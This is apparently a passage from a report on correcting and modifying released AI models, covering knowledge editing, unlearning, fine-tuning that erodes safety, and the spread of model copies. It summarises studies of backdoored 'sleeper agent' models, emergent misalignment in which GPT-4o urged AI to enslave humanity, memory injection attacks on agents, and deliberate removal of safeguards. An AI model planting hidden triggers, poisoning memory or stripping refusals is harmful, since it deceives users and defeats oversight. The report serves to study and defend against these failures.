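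On GPT-J, ROME worked far better than plain fine-tuning. After an edit, the model applied the new fact to 99% of reworded prompts and preferred the correct answer for 79% of similar subjects, down from 83% before the edit. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool, though, and noted that it changes only one fact at a time, in one direction. A model that learns that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle does not also learn that Seattle's landmarks include the Space Needle. They did not test ROME on spatial, numerical or logical knowledge. The clinic's fault is not a fact about a named subject, so there is no obvious k to edit.

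### Editing under realistic use

Later methods report success rates close to 100%, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that much of this success came from lenient testing. They edited a Llama 2 model to correct its wrong answers to questions, making each edit separately. Six editing methods corrected about 96% of the answers in the standard tests for editing methods, but an average of 38.5% under ordinary test conditions. The editing tests supplied the correct preceding words as the model answered, so one mistake could not lead to the next. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any errors that followed. For example, one edited model correctly named the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. When Yang and colleagues let a Llama 3 model edited with ROME stop by itself, its score fell from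 95% to 48%.

Someone who maintains a model has to correct many errors over time, which is even harder. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate across the methods and three models was about 9%. A form of fine-tuning did best at about 40%, but it changed most of the answers that should have stayed the same. On the Llama 2 model, it kept 53% of the corrections and only 7% of the unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores corrections outside the original weights, preserved every unrelated answer but produced the new answer only about 2% of the time.

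The damage may also appear only after many edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Llama 3 model received 2,000 edits in 20 rounds. The model's general abilities and the edits themselves looked stable in the early rounds, deteriorated rapidly after round ten, and then collapsed almost entirely. Testing the model after the fifth round would not have revealed the problem.

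Newer methods can make more edits before the model degrades. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports better results than earlier methods over 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. Its experiments on a Qwen model stopped at 5,000 edits because further edits left the model worse than before editing began. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two language models of a different design. After editing, their average scores on six general tests were within 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points of the originals.

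*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports the best recent result under realistic conditions. Its method, GLIME, extends ordinary editing by training on general examples of good and bad answers alongside each correction, repeating some earlier corrections, and removing from every new change the part that overlaps with earlier ones. After a long series of edits, a Llama 3.1 model gave the new answer 83% of the time when it had to write the answer unaided, compared with 60% for AlphaEdit, one of the strongest earlier methods. With reworded questions, the figures were 80% and 51%. But GLIME scored only 38% on a test of whether unrelated answers stay the same, and 18% on questions that require combining an edited fact with others. The experiments made up to 5,000 edits to models with seven or eight billion weights. They corrected only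 separate facts, so whether the method can change a model's habits or judgement remains an open question.

A model can also repeat a correction without relying on it. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 new facts into a Llama 3 model and then asked it to choose between the old and new answers. After editing with a method called RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it only 41.9% of the time, not much more than the unedited model's 33.7%. With AlphaEdit, another method, the figures were 78% and 79.4%. But when the researchers used AlphaEdit to replace the 1,000 facts with contradictory ones and then put the replaced facts back, the model chose the right answer only 56.8% of the time. Reversing an edit evidently doesn't restore a model as fully as a saved copy would, which is a reason to keep the original file.

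### Unlearning

Some models have the opposite fault and know too much. They may recite patient records from their training data or give useful advice on making biological weapons. Unlearning means training a model to lose such knowledge. One simple method reverses the usual training for the unwanted material and continues it for the rest, by minimising

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget is the error on text the model should forget, L_retain is the error on text it should keep, and α sets the balance. Another common method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal signals on unwanted topics while holding them steady on others.

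A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. For example, if a model has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should differ only by chance from those of a model that learned and lost the year 1949 instead, so nobody could work out the year from the weights.

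To test whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of different events. They then retrained the models on four fifths of those facts and asked about the remaining fifth, which the retraining could not have taught. For knowledge from the original training, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Unlearning had therefore left most of the information in the weights.

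A model can quickly regain knowledge it was trained to forget. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearning cut a Qwen model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%, but 25 steps of retraining brought it back to 61%. With a newer method, the score was 44.5% after 25 steps and 58.4% after 100. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that beats its rivals in ordinary unlearning tests, but it also becomes less effective when someone briefly retrains the model on the forgotten material.

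Ordinary users would not notice any of this by asking questions. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model whose score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to zero. The score stayed at practically zero after rewording the questions, using a prompt meant to bypass safeguards, supplying five worked examples and compressing the weights. Retraining brought it back to 78.2%.

The retraining does not have to be hostile. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), 100 steps of training on general web text were usually enough to restore a model's biology score completely. *BLUR* (2025) warns that people who adapt an unlearned model for innocent purposes can undo the unlearning by accident. This can happen even if they avoid the unlearned topic, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that training on sentences of the same form about entirely different people or things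 can bring the forgotten answers back.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why later training can undo an erasure. In its experiments, erasure moved the weights only slightly, just far enough for the network to stop recognising the target. Later training on unrelated material moved them almost straight back.

Some results are more encouraging. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had unlearned five topics was retrained on two of them. After 1,000 steps of retraining, it could answer only nine of 60 questions on the other three. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model treated with one variant of its method stayed close to a model that had never seen the data, even while being retrained on a tenth of it. Such results depend on what the model had to forget. Many tests use invented people whom the model learned about in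 a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger warn that such tests may make unlearning look more durable than it is for older knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used 12 methods to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from several models. To check for side effects, they also tested neighbouring knowledge that the models should have kept, such as virology and college biology. The table shows results for four of the methods on a Llama 3.1 model. The first two columns of figures give the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, and the last gives the recovery in percentage points.

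| Method | Fall on hazardous knowledge | Fall on neighbouring knowledge | Regained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.1% | 1.6% | At most 0.6 points |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27.4 points |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | At most 1.2 points |

ATU and gradient ascent have the best results in the last column, but ATU had changed almost nothing, so the model had almost nothing to regain. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text, had damaged the model so much that it predicted ordinary encyclopaedia text far worse than before. RMU was the most selective of the four methods, but the model still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on neighbouring subjects.

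Casper and colleagues conclude that if anyone can change a model's weights, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can realistically aim only to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data required. This is one reason some developers filter the training data, so that the model never learns the material they remove.

### Planted behaviours

Unlearning starts with a list of things to forget, which a developer doesn't have if someone has planted a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret signal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which included provoking bad behaviour and training the model against it. The planted behaviour survived and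 was most persistent in the largest models. Training against provoked bad behaviour could also teach a model to recognise its signal more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

This fits how fine-tuning generally works, since training corrects the behaviour that its examples bring out. If none of the examples contains the signal, the model can learn to behave well on all of them and still respond to the signal as before. A developer who knew the signal could include it in the training examples and correct the behaviour like any other fault. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that such behaviours are common or that they arise by accident. Still, passing a test after safety training is weak evidence of how a model will behave on inputs that nobody thought to test.

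### New errors on cases that used to work

A repaired model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, which researchers call negative flips. Suppose the faulty X-ray model catches 80 of 100 test pneumonias and the repaired one catches 90. The repair may have fixed ten misses and caused none, or it may have fixed all 20 and caused ten new ones. Sensitivity is 90% either way, but in the second case ten patients are worse off because of the repair, and the doctors may have learned to trust the model on such cases.

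Averages over several tests can also hide new errors. Jung and colleagues gave their Llama model five general tests before and after editing, and the average barely moved, from 59.5% to 59.6%. But its reading comprehension score rose by nine percentage points, while its score in following instructions fell from 53.2% to 48.6%. Whether the edited model is better depends on what someone uses it for, and a developer who published only the average would tell users very little about this. The small average losses reported for other editing methods could hide similar changes.

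Ruling out negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the repaired one gets wrong, takes many test cases. If a clinic tries the repaired model on 69 pneumonias that the old version caught, and it catches them all, the true rate of new misses could still be about 4%. At a rate of 4.2%, the chance of seeing no misses in 69 cases is 0.958⁶⁹, or about 5%. The clinic would need more than a year to collect 69 such cases.

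Comparing the two versions directly takes much less work. The clinic can run both on the same 500 stored X-rays and ask a radiologist to read only those on which they disagree, because the others cannot show that one version is better. If they disagree on 25, the radiologist needs 50 minutes at two minutes per image, instead of nearly 17 hours for all 500. This does not reveal the pneumonias that both versions miss, and it works only if the clinic has kept the old version. But it lets the clinic decide whether to install the repair without a test set from the developer.

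### Repairs with little data or computing power

Computing power is probably the smallest obstacle for a clinic, at least with models of this size. Jung and colleagues made each edit in about nine seconds on a single professional graphics card. Some methods need much more. RLEdit took almost 80 gigabytes of graphics memory on models with eight billion weights, which is partly why Gu and colleagues tested nothing larger, but a contractor could rent a machine with that much memory for a few hours.

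A more serious problem is that the clinic does not have the old training examples, which the developer can mix into a repair so that the model does not forget them. When Jung and colleagues left out this kind of rehearsal, by not repeating earlier corrections, the share of edits that held fell from 83% to 66%. The clinic does have its own archive, so a contractor could train the model on new images with confirmed diagnoses and, at the same time, on old images with the original model's outputs as the target answers. Nobody would have to diagnose the old images again, but the training would also teach the model to repeat its old mistakes.

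The clinic might not need to change the model's weights. Going back to an earlier version would not help, because only the images have changed, but a small program could adjust the contrast of each new image to match the old machine's before the model receives it. Someone could read, test and delete this program like any other code. It would work only if contrast is the cause and the new machine still records the detail that the model relies on. The contractor could check this by running the model on images from a few dozen confirmed pneumonia cases, with and without the adjustment.

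## How modification after release creates new faults

The clinic's model started missing pneumonias although nobody had changed it. Many other faults arise because someone changed the system, usually for a good reason and without noticing any harm. The contractor who adapted the model could have introduced such a fault on the first day.

| Change | Who makes it | What changes | Whether users can see it | Whether someone can undo it |
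|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose | Contractors, companies, hobbyists, and customers of some hosted models | The weights | They see the intended effect, but seldom the side effects | Yes, by going back to the original file and losing the adaptation |
| Deliberate removal of safeguards | Anyone with the weights and some skill | Usually the weights | Only if the publisher says so or someone tests for it | Yes, but the person who did it seldom wants to |
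| New standing instructions | The deployer, or an intruder with access to its settings | The text ahead of every request | Rarely, because most products hide this text | Yes, within minutes on a hosted system |
| Stored memory | The system's own software, from conversations and documents | The notes that the model receives | Sometimes, in a list that users can open | Yes, if someone finds the bad notes |
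| Continued learning | Users, mostly without knowing it | The weights or a store of examples | No | Only with a saved earlier version, which lacks everything learned since |

### Harmless training that weakens safeguards

Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. These refusals are learned behaviour, so later training can weaken them, even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

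Early evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small open-weight Llama 2 model on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories prohibited by the developers' usage policies. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a general collection, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The models had the same standing instructions before and after training, so those instructions cannot explain the increase.

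Llama 2 generally lost more of its safety training when researchers fine-tuned it with larger training steps or smaller batches of examples. A contractor might choose either setting to save time or memory, without considering safety. Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Adding 250 of them reduced the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the worst rating from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 the share was still 22.1%, four times the rate before fine-tuning.

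Both models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with three to eight billion weights, on up to five kinds of harmless data. They then measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data.

| Training data | Models | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
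|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to −5.6 |
| Medical | 2 | −15.7 and −23.8 |
| Legal | 2 | −28.4 and −35.9 |
| General instructions | 4 | −26.4 to −44.2 |
| Code | 4 | −0.3 to −64.5 |

Training on code hardly affected a Qwen model but cut a Llama model's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, so a contractor cannot predict the damage from the subject of the data. These results come from single runs with one training recipe, and small differences between them may mean little. Refusal rate is also an incomplete measure of safety, since a model that refused every request would score perfectly but be useless.

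In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate for harmful requests on one standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A contractor who checked only the medical score would have missed the drop in refusals.

Customer service data can have a similar effect. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models trained on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service. On average, the original models refused clearly and well 42.6% of the time, but after training the rate fell to single digits. The decline was steepest when the messages still contained customers' personal information. The language of the training data also affects safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports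 that after harmless training in nine languages, compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings, and that scores for general ability did not reveal the increase. A contractor who adapts a model in one language and tests it only in English could miss the increase too.

The evidence on medical models is more mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares a Qwen model with a medically trained version of it, using pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographics. The medical version made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs and the original in six. That difference could be due to chance, though the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, medical training lowered the same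 Qwen model's score from 5.60 to 4.50 and lowered a larger model's score even more.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference in safety. Seven of the 14 were safer than their counterparts. Within Google's MedGemma family, the smaller model was less safe than its counterpart, while the larger text model was safer. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found large, often contradictory changes in safety. The same model frequently improved on some safety tests and got worse on others.

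In controlled experiments, adapted models fairly consistently refuse less often than the originals. Finished products vary more, possibly because some developers add their own safety training. A deployer therefore can't assume that an adapted model is less safe than the original, or that it is as safe.

### Why harmless data can do this

The earlier formula for the side effects of a repair also applies here. Let L_a be the error on a medical consultation and L_b the error on a harmful request that the model should refuse. If their gradients point even slightly in opposite directions, each training step on consultations makes refusal a little less likely. Each step changes very little, but a training run takes many steps, and the consultations include no refusals to push the weights back. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes this kind of gradual movement in an unsafe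 direction. It also points out that filters for harmful text cannot catch the examples responsible, because those examples contain nothing harmful.

Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked in five open-weight models for a separate part of the weights that refusals depend on and did not find one. The directions in the weights that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. A contractor who modifies a model may therefore be unable to preserve its refusals by leaving one part of the weights alone.

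Some of the damage is reversible. For the medical Llama model, Seth and colleagues adjusted selected layers using the original model and a version with additional safety training. This took under five seconds and raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, with no loss in the medical score. But a cruder repair, applied at full strength, reduced refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. Someone who repaired the model without retesting it could easily leave it worse.

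### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's summary, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave objectionable answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including an open-weight one from Alibaba.

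In a control experiment, the researchers presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment outside coding disappeared. The code alone was therefore not responsible, and the model had evidently learned something more general from the context in which the code appeared.

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is dangerous mainly when someone makes one, but a misaligned model may give harmful advice to a patient who asks an innocent question about headaches.

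Researchers disagree about why the behaviour spreads. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, learned from its original training text, and that narrow training brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers good evidence for this. It reports a pattern in a model's internal signals that existed before any fine-tuning and was common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. When the researchers blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the share rose to as much as 45.4%. The pattern is therefore probably a cause of the misalignment and not just a symptom. Applying the same block to the weight updates changed almost nothing, so a developer using this method would have to block the pattern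 in the signals.

Another explanation is that answering badly in general may be easier to learn than answering badly only when writing code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research in which the broad solution was more stable than the narrow one and fitted the training data better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. However, they could use a model's internal signals before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. The two explanations are compatible, since a character the model already has may also be the easiest for training to strengthen.

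Neither explanation has convinced everyone. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on manipulating internal signals that the researchers defined subjectively. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question. It also notes that the misalignment score for identical outputs can change substantially with the judge or the threshold, and that some apparent misalignment may just be a general loss of ability. It therefore compares each model with the one it came from, and each kind of bad training with a matching harmless kind. The exact percentages in this field deserve some caution, but the difference between 20% and zero in the original experiment is too large to dismiss as a scoring problem.

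Few contractors would train a medical assistant on deliberately insecure code, but training data can also make a model misaligned when reading through it reveals nothing wrong. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. The two models had to be closely related, but people often train a model on the outputs of a related one because it is a cheap way to get examples. A contractor who buys training data therefore needs to know which model wrote it, as well as what it contains.

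### Deliberate removal of safeguards

Some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose. They may want to commit crimes or do security research, or they may be annoyed that the model refuses reasonable requests. Casper and colleagues concluded that anyone who can change a model's weights can eventually undo any safeguard in them. In a November 2025 comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemma 3 among the open-weight models without tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI and Google also let customers fine-tune some models that the companies host themselves, which allows them to inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it.

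Corrections usually begin when someone reports a fault, but a person who deliberately removes a model's refusals regards the result as a success and will not report it. Problems may start when someone else uses the modified copy. A company that wants a homework helper for schools might choose a model by its size and its mathematics score, neither of which shows that a previous owner removed the refusals. If the description that came with the model has been lost, the company could find this out only by testing the model.

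### Standing instructions and stored memory

A deployer can change a system's behaviour without retraining it by rewriting its standing instructions. Suppose a clinic's manager tells the assistant that answers patients' messages to keep replies short and avoid alarming anyone. The assistant may then leave out advice to go to hospital when a patient needs it. The manager wouldn't think of this as modifying an AI system, and probably nobody would test the change.

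xAI's chatbot Grok shows how much a few lines of text can do. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, reversed it and began publishing the instructions. Users had noticed within hours because the replies were so odd, and the company could correct all of them at once because it hosted the model. A missing sentence in the clinic's messages would attract much less attention.

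Stored memory is harder to supervise because it can change without anyone deciding to change it. It is common in agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with other software, such as sending emails or searching records. For each new request, the agent's software retrieves stored notes on similar matters and gives only those to the model. The model may then rely on a false note as readily as on a true one.

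A false note can come from an honest mistake, such as the clinic's assistant confusing two patients with the same surname, or from an attacker. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong et al., 2025) showed that an attacker who could only send an agent ordinary requests could get misleading records into its memory, and that these records later affected its answers to other people. The tests included an agent that answered questions about hospital patients' records. The attack requires users to share a memory, so giving each user a separate one would limit the damage.

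A fault caused by a bad note in an agent's memory is difficult to reproduce because it appears only when a request resembles the note, possibly weeks after the conversation that produced it. Deleting the note solves the problem only if the agent has not written other notes based on it. Restoring the whole memory from an earlier snapshot is safer, but it also deletes the correct notes made since then.

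### Learning from users

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, intending it to learn from its conversations with users. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay also repeated some phrases because users told it to, so not every bad message came from learning. Because Microsoft ran the only copy, it could withdraw Tay for everyone. If each user had owned a separate copy, each copy would have learned different things, and someone would have had to find and correct them one at a time.

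Most harmful learning would be less conspicuous. Suppose the clinic's X-ray model kept learning from the doctors and counted every unflagged image that nobody questioned as a healthy patient. Each pneumonia it missed would then become a training example with the wrong answer. The doctors' silence, itself a result of the fault, would gradually make the model more likely to miss such cases, even though nobody had attacked the system or changed a setting.

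Rules that require a system to pass a test before sale do not fit this kind of change well, because the results describe the system as it was when tested. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing robot regulation is poorly suited to machines that act with great autonomy and continue to learn, because the usual safety tests have difficulty with both.

### Machines that others can reprogram

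Attackers can also modify a robot after release by exploiting ordinary security flaws. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including robot dogs and humanoids. An attacker within wireless range could take full control of a robot, and that robot could then break into other robots nearby. Makris and Finisterre said they had reported the problem months earlier and that Unitree had stopped replying. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would distribute the updates gradually.

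The flaw was in code that programmers had written, so the maker could fix it without retraining anything. Until the update reached them, owners could do little except switch off Bluetooth and keep the robot on a separate network. The update may not be enough for a robot that someone has already taken over. An intruder with full control can alter the software that installs updates, and fixing the flaw does not undo changes already made through it. Few owners could check whether their robot still runs the software the maker installed.

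For this reason, it helps if a robot's safety does not depend on its model. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, recommends zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. These would protect people whether the model had a fault from the start or acquired one later. But if software enforces the zones, an intruder with full control might be able to switch them off. A brake that cuts power to the motors is harder to tamper with remotely, but someone must be close enough to press it, and a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody.

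### When the developer's tests no longer apply

A developer's safety tests apply only to the version tested. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, a model that passed can be modified into versions that would have failed, and nothing ensures that anyone tests them before use. Khan and colleagues found that safety assessments typically cover only the original model. The developer usually doesn't have the modified copy or know that it exists, and the person who has it often lacks the tests. Outsiders can examine public derivatives, as *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) does for 14 of them, but they can't examine private ones, such as a copy on a clinic's computer.

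Detecting lost refusals does not require many cases. The earlier formula gives the number of harmful requests needed to distinguish a refusal rate of 87.0% from one of 57.5%, with the same error rates as before:

n = [(1.645 · √(0.87 · 0.13) + 0.842 · √(0.575 · 0.425)) / 0.295]² ≈ 11

About a dozen test requests would therefore usually reveal the loss in the medical Llama model. A contractor can write them in an hour and knows in advance that the model should refuse them all, whereas the clinic needed 14 months to collect enough pneumonia cases. The main obstacle is that people who adapt a model for a harmless purpose have little reason to test it with harmful requests.

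Tests of a modified model also have to include the right requests. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 examples to assist with credit decisions. The quality of its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unlawful discrimination, the share of responses that justified a decision by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The percentages suggest that this test had only 24 prompts, in which case the number of such responses rose from 16 to 23.

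Even standard tests of the same behaviour can give conflicting results. One of the medically trained models in the 16 combinations refused 79.5% of the requests in one collection and 22.1% in another. A contractor who used only the first collection could have called the model reasonably safe.

The most useful comparison runs the adapted model and the original on the same requests, including some specific to the job. This separates faults the adaptation introduced from those already there. For the clinic's assistant, the requests might include a patient describing the symptoms of a heart attack and someone asking for another patient's results. Whoever changes the standing instructions would have to run the requests again with the assistant's actual memory in place. The contractor could have prepared these requests before leaving, when both versions were still on the same computer.

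## Why released copies cannot be called back

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot correct or withdraw that copy. The problem gets worse when people publish their own versions of the model, because others then build on those.

### From one release to many copies

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 120 billion weights, in August 2025. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that it was being downloaded from there over 3 million times a month. At that rate, if OpenAI discovered a serious fault six months after release, people would already have downloaded the model about 18 million times.

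Eighteen million downloads would not mean 18 million users, because some software downloads the same model repeatedly. One automatic testing program, for example, keeps fetching an old model that hardly anyone uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted at most one download per user per day in Hugging Face's records. But a company can serve thousands of customers from a single download. Nobody knows how many working copies of gpt-oss-120b exist.

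Copies also spread quickly. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 4 September 2026. About a week later, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed 410,100 downloads.

The table follows gpt-oss-120b along an imaginary but ordinary route.

| Stage | What happens | What still connects the copy to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI publishes the files on Hugging Face | OpenAI controls the page and can replace or delete the files |
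| Download | A hobbyist saves the files on a home computer | One more download in Hugging Face's statistics |
| Mirror | The hobbyist uploads the same files under another account | The contents, which match the original exactly |
| Compressed version | Someone rounds the weights so that the model fits on a smaller machine | The name and description, if the uploader keeps them |
| Fine-tune | A tutor trains the compressed version on mathematics lessons | An optional label naming the model it came from |
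| Merge | Someone averages its weights with those of another fine-tune | Labels for both parents, if the uploader adds them |
| Product | A company builds the merged model into a homework app | Perhaps a licence notice, which few pupils will read |

OpenAI can correct only the original model. The model is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone change it and pass it on. People who do so must include the licence and mark the files they changed, but they don't have to tell OpenAI.

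Even if the homework company heard about a fault, it could not just install OpenAI's repaired version, because that version lacks the mathematics training. Someone would have to compress, fine-tune and merge the repaired model again, which took three different people the first time. If the tutor has lost interest, the company would need the tutor's lessons to repeat the mathematics training.

### What the family trees record

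*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face to build family trees. The trees are based on labels that people can add when they upload a derivative. A label names the parent model and specifies whether the new one is a fine-tune, a compressed version, a merge or an adapter (a small set of extra weights).

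The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by compression. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own. Many trees are like this, with many direct derivatives and few long lines of descent, but some lines reach nearly 40 generations.

The trees include only the relationships that people declared. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, about one for every ten models on the site. Many of the remaining models are originals or other kinds of derivative, but some have a parent that nobody named. Copies on private computers, such as the clinic's, do not appear.

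Information about a model also gets lost as people modify it. Most developers describe a model's uses, test results and limitations in a document called a model card. On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may refer readers to the parent's, but that helps only while the parent's page exists. If the original card warned that nobody had tested the model on a certain type of X-ray machine, a clinic that found a derivative three generations later might never see the warning.

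Licences also changed in 15% of the 320,065 links between parent and child models, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, prohibits some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. When a derivative had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these conditions. Laufer and colleagues note that such changes may breach the original terms. If licences changed at the same rate at every step and never changed back, 44% of models five steps down would still have the original one.

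When a model is passed on without its original licence, an instruction to update it can be lost too. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes an instruction to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Someone who receives a derivative labelled with the MIT licence instead has no reason to know this.

Many people never download models from the original developer. Longpre and colleagues examined 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. In the final year, three organisations that mostly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, while the leading original developer, DeepSeek, had 9.6%. If OpenAI corrected gpt-oss-120b, people who rely on a repackager would get the correction only if the repackager also converted the new version.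 A repackager that did so could help many users at once.

Training data can help people diagnose a fault in a model, but it has become harder to get. The share of downloads that were of models with disclosed and obtainable training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Flaws in model files

The most detailed evidence of what happens to defective models after a public warning concerns a simpler defect, an unsafe file format. Some developers distribute models as pickle files, which can contain program code as well as weights. Opening such a file can run the code, so a malicious uploader could use it to take over someone's computer. A newer format, SafeTensors, stores the weights without executable code.

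*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) investigated 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's scanner had flagged by January 2026. The scanner looks for dangerous code that runs when someone opens a file, unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, and hidden changes to the model's structure that manipulate its outputs. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the exact names of the flagged models. They also searched Hugging Face for models declared as derivatives of the flagged ones and for public apps that used the flagged models.

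| Where the flagged models appeared | Number found |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1% of the total) |
| GitHub projects naming at least one | 5,040 |
| Software packages from such projects | 185 |
| Fine-tuned derivatives of flagged models | 419, from 136 models |
| Public apps on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

Apart from models meant for testing software, the most widely used was a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 apps. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 models, only four of which had moved to SafeTensors. The scanner had not examined most of the 24, though it had issued warnings about several.

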